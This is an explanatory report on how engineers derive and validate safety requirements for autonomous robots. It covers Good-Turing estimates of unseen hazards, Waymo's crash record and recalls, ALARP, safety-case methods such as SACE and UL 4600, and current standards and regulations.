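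Both robots have about 100 dangerous events in the first 100 million miles. If the robot has ten common dangers, its engineers have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of missing any of them, so hardly any risk remains once they have fixed what they saw. If it has 10,000 rare dangers, its engineers fix about ten times as many faults, but the robot only improves from one dangerous event every million miles to one every 1.01 million.

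A distribution has a heavy tail when rare kinds of event make up a large part of the total. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to rely on simply driving until something fails and then fixing it. He presents this as a possibility, and one of his slides has a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution". Real robots presumably have some common dangers and a great many rare ones.

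The calculation also underestimates how much risk engineers can remove if one fix can deal with several dangers. Koopman himself says it will help to generalise from road data to whole classes of unusual situation. Suppose the 10,000 dangers fall into 100 families of 100, one of which contains everything that makes the ground slippery. Each family would produce an event about once in 100 million miles, so engineers would expect to see 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%, of the families in that distance. If each fix worked for a whole family, the engineers would remove about 63% of the risk instead of 1%.

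This strengthens the case for writing requirements in terms of grip rather than snow. But engineers have to recognise which family an accident belongs to, and their fix has to work for accidents in that family that nobody has seen yet.

### Counting the kinds seen only once

Both robots have had 100 events, but engineers can tell them apart by how often each kind of event repeats. With ten common dangers, each kind turns up about ten times, while with 10,000 rare ones, nearly every event is the only one of its kind.

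The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, makes use of this difference. The share of the risk that comes from dangers nobody has seen yet is approximately

number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of events.

One way to see why is to remove an event from the log and check whether any others of its kind remain. If none do, the event would have surprised anyone relying on the rest of the log. The proportion of past events that would have been surprises is a fair guide to the chance that the next event will be one.

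The mathematics is short. Suppose a danger occurs at a rate of r per mile, independently of the others, and the robot drives m miles. The chance of not seeing the danger at all is e^(−rm), and the chance of seeing it exactly once is rm·e^(−rm). Adding up over all the dangers gives

expected rate of harm from unseen dangers = Σ r·e^(−rm)

expected number of kinds seen exactly once = Σ rm·e^(−rm).

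The second sum is exactly m times the first, so dividing the number of kinds seen once by the miles driven estimates how often the unseen dangers occur. Dividing that rate by the overall rate of events gives the share above. Neither step requires knowing how many dangers there are or how common each one is.

For the robot with ten common dangers, the expected number of kinds seen once is 10 × 10 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005, so the estimated share of unseen risk is practically zero. For the other robot, the expected number is 10,000 × 0.01 × e^(−0.01), or about 99. About 99 of its 100 events are therefore of kinds seen only once, so the engineers should expect about 99% of the risk to remain after they have fixed every danger in the log.

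The estimate is unreliable when there are only a few events. It also measures how often unseen dangers occur, not how much harm they do, so a log full of minor collisions is poor evidence about rare fatal dangers. The biggest practical difficulty is that someone has to decide which events count as the same kind.

### The driverless record

Waymo publishes more about its mileage and crashes than other robotaxi companies. It compares its cars with human drivers on the surface streets of the same cities, adjusting for the areas where its cars drive most, and the results are very good.

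| Crashes up to June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 88 | 169 | 48% |

(The counts in the top two rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences.) Luck can't explain a gap this large. With three serious crashes, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is about 7.8, far below 58. An earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, accepted by the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found similar reductions. Waymo reports that this analysis showed 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

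Researchers outside the company have reached the same general conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report even trivial bumps, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The judgements were subjective and the mileage came from Waymo, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against the cars.

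None of these 64 crashes was fatal. By the rule of three, zero fatal crashes in 50 million miles is still consistent with a rate of up to 6 per 100 million miles. The human drivers in the study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so on this evidence alone, Waymo's cars could have been nearly three times as likely as human drivers to be in one. The data on serious injuries make that unlikely, though they don't measure deaths separately.

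The study's crash types also show how much the Good-Turing estimate depends on how the crashes are sorted. Four types appear exactly once among the 64 crashes: backing into something, hitting a fixed object, hitting a pedestrian and hitting a motorcyclist. That would put the share of unseen risk at 4/64, or about 6%. But these types describe the collisions rather than the causal paths that led to them. If each crash had its own cause, the share would be 100%. Outsiders can't easily sort the crashes by cause, because companies redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions and removed some entirely.

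The comparison has other limits. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people in them to injure. Teoh and colleagues also warn that beating human drivers doesn't by itself make a car "safe", because the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police records count human drivers' crashes the same way. Its crash rate therefore leaves out other problems, such as a robotaxi holding up an ambulance.

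### Dangers found in service

While Waymo was building this record, it also had to recall its cars for several kinds of behaviour discovered on the road. Such recalls usually involve a software update or a restriction on where the cars can go, and rarely require taking the cars to a garage.

In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating seven collisions between Waymo cars and gates or chains. Waymo had reported nine more by the end of the year, according to InsideEVs, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Waymo released new software in November 2024 and had installed it on every affected car by 26 December. It formally recalled 1,212 cars the following May (NHTSA, 2025). Waymo said the update had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, according to CBS News, so some may still happen.

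Waymo's recall over school buses shows how a requirement can look satisfied when it isn't. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and wait until the lights go off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then set off again too early. A test that checked only whether the car stopped could have ended in a pass before the car set off again. The report also mentions features Waymo designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, which suggests that one sensible rule may have interfered with another.

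In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. The software had recognised the water and slowed the car, but did not stop it. Waymo restricted the service in bad weather, reviewed similar situations on faster roads and recalled 3,791 cars, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Through the review, Waymo tried to address a group of related dangers after seeing one of them.

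Freeway construction zones show how difficult that can be. The Washington Times (2026) lists 13 occasions when Waymo cars drove into them: one on 11 April and five on 19 April around Phoenix, and seven on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area. On 16 June, Waymo began updating the software to detect and avoid closed zones, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a page that republishes the regulator's data. But between 1 October and 9 November, its cars had another 11 incidents involving closed freeway lanes. None led to a collision or an injury, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars and took them off freeways while it worked on a better remedy. Either the June update missed part of the family or the autumn incidents had a different cause.

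The other recall that day was for cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled to them by hand.

The construction-zone incidents are also clearly not independent trials. Thirteen incidents happened on only three days, probably because several cars met the same closure and made the same mistake. Someone who treated them as 13 separate pieces of evidence would be overconfident in their estimate of how often cars enter construction zones.

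The recalls are consistent with Koopman's heavy tail, since new kinds of danger kept appearing after tens of millions of miles, but they don't prove it. Waymo had moved into new cities and onto freeways, so new conditions account for some of the new dangers. Recalls are also a biased sample, because a danger that appears several times is more likely to lead to an investigation than one that appears once. Using the Good-Turing estimate would require the company's complete log of dangerous events, sorted by cause and by the conditions in which they happened.

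Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" for dealing with rare events that companies haven't listed, provided that the companies get serious about how well it works. Remote assistance could help a car that stops in front of something strange and asks a person what to do, but it is less useful for one that drives between the cones at speed without detecting anything wrong.

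### How a good average can hide a dangerous path

The crash figures and the recalls are consistent, because the average crash rate can stay low while one kind of situation remains dangerous. People who like or dislike robotaxis tend to quote only the evidence that supports their view.

Suppose Waymo's cars had another fault that caused one crash with a serious injury every 100 million miles. Over 271.3 million miles, it would add about 2.7 such crashes to the three on record, nearly doubling the total, but the cars would still have about 90% fewer than human drivers over the same distance. At the fleet's recent pace of about 50 million miles every three months, the fault would seriously injure about two people a year. Engineers should fix such a fault, but nobody could have spotted it from the average crash rate.

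A newly found path may also have harmed nobody so far. The incidents behind the recalls for gates and closed lanes involved no reported injuries, so removing them from the record would not improve its injury figures. They still matter because a car that enters a construction zone at speed may hit a worker. Waymo's comparison with human drivers doesn't cover that danger well, since its human benchmark leaves out freeways.

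The risk is also spread unevenly. If a car starts moving too soon after stopping for a school bus, nearly all the danger falls on the children crossing there. A passenger who never travels near a school may be much safer in a robotaxi than in an ordinary taxi, while those children are exposed to a fault that barely changes the average risk.

The recalls don't show that the cars drive worse than people. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and drive into floods, but they aren't subject to recalls. When Waymo finds a fix that works, it can install it on every car within weeks, which is an advantage over correcting human drivers one at a time. A recall shows that a fault exists, but the number of recalls doesn't measure how often the fault causes harm. Similarly, Teoh and colleagues observe that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to shut down both programmes, but that such events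 may not represent the wider record.

A company can use the average to decide whether replacing human drivers with its cars would reduce injuries overall, and there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars do so on surface streets. To decide what to fix next, a company needs to study individual incidents, including those in which nobody was hurt.

### Robots with fewer hours

Few other robots have nearly as much experience as Waymo's, whose 271.3 million miles amount to nearly 11 million hours of driving at an average of 25 mph. A small company with 20 guide robots in care homes, each working eight hours a day, would accumulate 58,400 hours in a year. If no resident fell because of a robot in that time, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one fall every 19,500 hours, or an average of three a year across the 20 robots. The company couldn't justify claiming a much lower rate from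 its record alone.

Alexander and colleagues say that testing alone can't justify a claim that software fails dangerously less often than once in 10,000 hours. Even a claim of one failure per 10,000 hours requires 30,000 hours without a failure, by the rule of three. The 20 guide robots could run for that many hours in about six months, but at one failure per 10,000 hours they would still have nearly six dangerous failures a year. Alexander and colleagues add that engineers can build a strong claim from several weaker ones. The company could combine its operating hours with an analysis of the stairs, a low speed limit and tests in many situations, but it would have to show that these don't all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

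A record without accidents is even weaker evidence of safety if nobody has to report them. In the US, NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles on public roads. It doesn't require them to report mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage. The NHTSA requirement doesn't cover a guide robot in a care home, because it isn't a road vehicle. If no other rule requires the robot's maker to collect and report incidents, a lack of reports may mean either that there were no falls or that nobody recorded them.

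When some incidents go unreported, the upper limit from the rule of three has to be divided by the fraction that are reported. If staff report only one fall in ten, a year without a report is consistent with an average of up to 30 falls a year, not three. Under-reporting is common even where people have a legal duty to report. Waymo's human benchmarks, for example, assume that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

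Scattered records also make it hard to recognise a pattern. Ten care homes might each have one incident in which a robot mistakes a dark stair carpet for a level floor, and the staff of each home would think it an isolated oddity. Someone would need to see all ten reports to recognise a recurring danger. NHTSA was able to open its inquiry into gates and chains because it had seven collisions to compare.

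The makers of small fleets can get more evidence by recording near misses as well as injuries. The care-home company might log every time staff had to grab or stop a robot. This would probably happen much more often than a fall, so useful data would build up sooner. Suppose staff intervened 50 times in a month, and 20 of those interventions had a cause that appeared only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 40% of future interventions would have causes that nobody had seen yet. The company would know that its list of requirements was probably far from complete before anyone had fallen down the stairs. It couldn't assume that the same 40% applied to falls, because the causes that most often worry staff may not be the ones that injure residents.

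## When a set of safety requirements is good enough

Even if its log of near misses shows gaps in its list of requirements, the care-home company has to decide whether to keep its guide robots running. If it waited for a complete list, it would never run them, so it needs a standard that an incomplete list can meet. British health and safety law provides one that long predates such robots.

### Foreseeable harm and practicable measures

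Under that law, makers and employers must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, describe this as taking every reasonable measure to reduce a risk. Engineers first apply established good practice, and weigh costs against benefits only where no such practice fits. The risk must also be tolerable, and some risks are too high to accept outside exceptional circumstances.

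Dogramadzi and colleagues set out what a maker has to show if its robot harms someone. At least one of these must be true:

- The harm was not foreseeable.
- The safety measures that the maker left out were not reasonably practicable.
- The harm was outside the scope of the maker's undertaking.

(The paper's second condition refers to measures "taken", but the condition makes sense only for measures the maker did not take.) The maker must show this objectively, with no allowance for its own qualities, so a new company cannot use inexperience as an excuse.

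Suppose the guide robot navigates using lidar, which measures distances with a laser. One home has a clear glass door between the lounge and the conservatory. The laser passes through the glass, so the robot detects only open floor and leads a resident into the door. The company hadn't thought of glass, though anyone walking the route would have seen the door.

Nobody foresaw the harm, but it was foreseeable because a qualified engineer could plausibly have identified it. Hawkins and colleagues give see-through doors as an example of something lidar may fail to detect.

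The company would also struggle to show that preventing the harm was impracticable. Suppose 200 homes each have one such door, a robot hits each door once in five years, and one collision in ten injures a resident. The robots would then cause four injuries a year. Marking the glass at £30 a door would cost £6,000. The case for adding a second type of sensor at £2,000 a robot is harder to judge, because once the glass is marked, the sensor would prevent only the injuries that the markings don't.

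The company might argue instead that it never meant its robots for care homes with glass doors. That argument could work if it had told the homes about this limit and checked for glass doors before installing a robot. But if it sold the robot for care homes in general, it undertook to deal with ordinary features such as glass doors.

So the company fails all three conditions, which seems right. A harder case is a visitor who leans a sheet of glass against the corridor wall an hour before the robot passes. No survey would have shown that sheet, but a team that had considered transparent surfaces in general would have been ready for it. Whether a harm was foreseeable therefore depends on how generally one describes it, and after an accident people are tempted to pick the description that makes it look obvious. The standard also rises over time, because a company that knows a robot has hit a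 glass door in one home can't call the next collision unforeseeable.

A maker can sometimes meet the standard with a barrier that works whatever causes the hazard. Anderson and Dennis wrote an example safety case for an imaginary robot that floats on a nuclear waste pond. To prevent collisions, whiskers around the robot cut power to its propellers on contact. The whiskers are simple enough for engineers to estimate how often they will fail, but they can't steer the robot away, and if they trip too often, the operators may disable them. Anderson and Dennis conclude that existing approaches to safety still apply to autonomous robots. Their conclusion is believable for a pond, since they describe nuclear environments as generally well constrained.

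### Writing doubts into the safety case

The company has to set out its reasons for thinking the robot is safe enough, which it can do in a safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for Britain's defence laboratory, build one from claims, evidence and arguments that link the two. The company might claim that the robot will not lead residents into glass doors. It could offer a survey of the routes and a trial at every door as evidence, and it would have to argue that the survey found all the doors.

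A "defeater" is a reason why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a trial in which the robot hit a door. An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt it, such as the possibility that a curtain hid the conservatory door when the surveyor visited. Bloomfield and colleagues list untreated hazards, personal bias and insufficient testing among the sources of doubt, and suggest that teams also look for doubts by arguing the opposite case.

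*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers must either answer a defeater, meaning a doubt about the safety argument, or explicitly accept it as residual risk. No team can fully answer the doubt that "there may be a hazard nobody has identified". A team can reduce this doubt with a survey, a second analysis by different people and tests in many situations, but somebody then has to accept the remaining risk.

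Reviewers can then see what the team accepted and why. But a general doubt copied into every safety case is useless, because nobody can act on it. A specific doubt, such as "The conservatory was locked on the day of the survey", is much better, because someone can go back with a key and survey the room. Bloomfield and colleagues say that combining several doubts into one level of confidence is still a research topic, and that in many situations engineers rely on qualitative judgement.

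Chen and colleagues try to make safety cases complete by dividing the work into requirements, testing and the period after release, and examining each under six headings: people, machine, material, method, measurement and environment. A team could still leave the glass door out under "environment". The approach they build on aims for confidence that no credible new information would overturn, and it is hard to see how anyone could have that confidence in a robot that works in open surroundings. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) argues that such systems are never perfectly valid, and that engineers cannot validate them permanently because the surroundings keep changing.

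### York's SACE method

Hawkins and colleagues divide the work of building a safety case into eight stages. Engineers derive and validate the requirements mainly in the first four.

In stage 1, the team defines what the robot does by itself, the conditions in which it will work and the scenarios it may meet there. The guide robot's team should identify the glass door at this stage, and record that it is made of glass as well as that it is a door. Similarly, a shuttle bus's team may need to list children and adults separately. But too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. The team validates the scenarios by having a range of experienced people review them, and can also compare them with records from robots already in service.

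In stage 2, the team identifies hazardous scenarios from the robot's interactions and decisions. For example, the robot might be escorting a resident towards a closed glass door and decide to carry on. The team then also has to validate this set of scenarios.

Stage 3 produces a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the robot must operate to control the hazards. For instance, the robot must not lead anyone through a doorway until it has confirmed that the door is open. The team must show that this is enough to control the hazard.

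In stage 4, the team breaks the concept down into requirements for parts of the robot, such as the distance at which a sensor must detect glass, and validates those too. The later stages cover the design, the failures it could introduce, operation outside the intended conditions, and verification. If the designers learn that their new sensor misses glass at an angle, they must revisit the list of hazards.

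SACE requires the team to argue that it has identified the relevant scenarios "completely and correctly", yet Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario for somewhere like an urban street. They instead ask for evidence that the scenarios are "sufficiently" complete, and for a robot designed to adapt safely to events nobody planned for. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as a method for "complex but known" domains, which fits a care home better than a city after an earthquake. SACE also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, and covers only the work done before release.

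### UL 4600 and surprises in service

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the system's whole life cycle (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025, *A modular risk concept for complex systems*). UL, which publishes the standard, says it prescribes topics the safety case must address. But the standard has no pass mark, and UL says it does not cover acceptable levels of risk.

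Makers deal with surprises partly by tracking safety performance indicators, which are measurements related to safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives collisions as an example of a lagging indicator, and pedestrians missed by a single sensor as an example of a leading indicator, which can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

Suppose the guide robot has a laser and an ultrasonic sensor, and the safety case includes a claim that the laser misses at most one surface in 10,000. In the first month, the robots pass 10,000 surfaces and the ultrasonic sensor detects five that the laser missed. If the claim were true, the laser would miss five or more surfaces in only about one month in 270. The company should conclude that its safety case is wrong, even though no robot has touched anything.

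This is an advantage over a method that ends at release, but the count leaves out any surface that both sensors miss. Since the standard sets no level of acceptable risk, a maker could also choose a limit so lenient that the indicator never raises an alarm.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A robot may be able to detect for itself that something is unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews ways to detect inputs that differ from what a learned model can handle. It uses a car's traffic-sign detector to illustrate three kinds of gap. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions a European car is designed for. A rare European sign is within those conditions but hardly appears in the training images. A model may also fail to learn a sign because of how its training was set up.

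Hodge and colleagues think this kind of detection can support a safety case throughout the robot's life. Developers can use it as a criterion for accepting software before release, and later to check whether their design assumptions still hold. Hodge and colleagues don't present it as a guarantee, and they warn that recognising when a robot has left its intended conditions "is not simple in complex environments".

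A dangerous input can also look familiar, as San Francisco's dark traffic lights did. At the glass door, the laser's readings look like those from an empty conservatory, so a check for unfamiliar readings would raise no alarm. The same check might raise an alarm in a corridor full of balloons, which is harmless.

A detector for unfamiliar situations could easily raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a guide robot meets 1,000 situations a day and one in 10,000 is unfamiliar. If its detector flags 95% of unfamiliar situations and 1% of familiar ones, staff will get about ten false alarms a day and a correct one every ten or eleven days, so they may soon stop responding.

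### Fallbacks and revisions

The robot also needs a safe fallback for when an alarm is correct. Stopping may not be enough. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) makes this point about robotaxis that halted on San Francisco's streetcar tracks. The fallback therefore needs its own analysis and tests in the places where the robot will use it.

Hodge and colleagues say that the robot should log evidence that it has violated its requirements, and that its makers need a plan for responding to alarms. The plan should specify what happens immediately, how the makers will assess the problem and how they will fix it. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts at a 2024 workshop wanted makers to learn from near misses too. The experts also warned that software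 updates to machines in service can bring new risks. An update that makes the guide robot stop for glass might also make it stop on shiny floors, so the company would have to review every part of the safety case that the update affects.

### The public as test subjects

If makers are still completing a robot's safety requirements after its release, the people around it become test subjects. A resident may have agreed to use a guide robot, but a visitor who meets it in the corridor has not.

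This objection is right about the glass door, because the company let residents discover a problem it could have found in an afternoon. It is less persuasive about dangers that no practical search would have revealed. The only way to avoid those completely is never to release the robot, and then residents would suffer any falls the robot would have prevented.

Makers can limit the harm by deploying only a few robots at first, although a hidden fault will then take longer to appear. Suppose a fault injures someone once in 10,000 hours of operation on average, and the company needs 30 days after the first injury to find and fix it. With 20 robots working eight hours a day, the first injury takes about two months to appear on average, and the fault injures about 0.5 more people before the fix. With 2,000 robots, the first injury takes less than a day on average, but the fault injures about 48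 more people before the fix.

It doesn't settle the question of consent, though. Morozov and colleagues ask whether the public, experts, politicians or the people who deal directly with the machines should decide what risk is acceptable, but they give no answer. Koopman (2024) suggests that after each crash, members of the public will ask whether they would have avoided it themselves. If so, good average safety figures may not reassure them.

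Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as a set of constraints on a system. McGeorge and Glomsrud explain that sufficient risk reduction would typically be one constraint, while others could address social, legal and ethical concerns. For example, a constraint could forbid makers from putting extra risk on a particular group. A robotaxi company could not then excuse endangering children at school buses by pointing to its low overall injury rate. Constraints answer the objection better than an average does, but somebody still has to choose them.

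### Current rules for robot makers

The main standards and laws differ in what they require makers to produce.

| Rule | Status | Hazard list, process or evidence from use |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Process: makers show before sale that the machine meets health and safety requirements |
| ISO 10218:2025, for industrial robots | Published | Closest to a hazard list: set requirements for protective functions |
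| ISO 13482:2014, for personal care robots | Revision awaiting approval in June 2026 | Hazard list |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024, for AI in road vehicles | Published | Process, with monitoring in use |
| UL 4600, for autonomous products | Published | Process, with evidence from use |

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive, which still covers machines placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a machine that uses AI for safety, for instance to detect people, would have come under both this Regulation and the EU's AI Act, but since 27 July 2026 the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

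Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that this temporarily leaves the AI in such machines without equivalent rules of its own. EUROGIP points out that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full, although the harmonised standards on AI that would support them are not yet available. Until then, makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act.

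ISO 10218 covers robots in places such as factories. OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards* calls the 2025 version the first major revision since 2011, with explicit requirements for safety functions, robots that work alongside people, and cybersecurity. Fixed requirements suit these robots fairly well because employers can control who and what comes near them.

The 2014 version of ISO 13482 lists hazards expected to be common, so that inspectors can check every robot against the same baseline. The maker still has to find any hazards specific to a site. The final draft of the revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial uses and includes conditions for physical contact between robots and people.

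For cars, Chen and colleagues summarise ISO/PAS 8800 as a life cycle in which developers identify hazards specific to AI, check their training data, monitor the system while it runs and learn from its use. American law may also come to require safety cases. ULSE, the organisation behind UL 4600, describes a bill that would require makers of autonomous trucks to show that their trucks are at least as safe as those without automated driving.

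Humanoid robots don't fit neatly into the industrial or service category, since the same model might carry boxes in a warehouse and laundry in a home. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* is meant to cover requirements common to both categories, but it was only a working draft in April 2026. Humanoids also have to balance. Cutting the power makes a robot on a pond safer, but a standing humanoid may fall on somebody, so it needs a different requirement, perhaps that it kneel before switching off.

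### What regulators want to see

In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies met researchers in Manchester to discuss inspection robots. The bodies covered workplace safety, nuclear sites, railways, shipping, aviation and the environment. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* reports their views without attributing them.

Participants wanted a safety case to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. They also expected a systematic hazard analysis, a comparison of several designs to show that risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and measures against foreseeable misuse. They wanted tests in simulation and in restricted places before wider use, proof that a person can step in, and a safety system independent of the AI. The amount of evidence should be proportional to the complexity of the robot's function.

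A maker can produce most of this evidence before release. Participants also listed describing the robot's surroundings completely as a challenge, and the group that discussed railways gave trespassers as an example of something human-operated systems can often manage better.

The workshop's organisers favour reference safety cases, which are templates that makers can adapt to their own robots. These should save time and help new companies account for hazards that others have found. They could also spread omissions. If a template has no entry for glass, every company that uses it might leave glass out.
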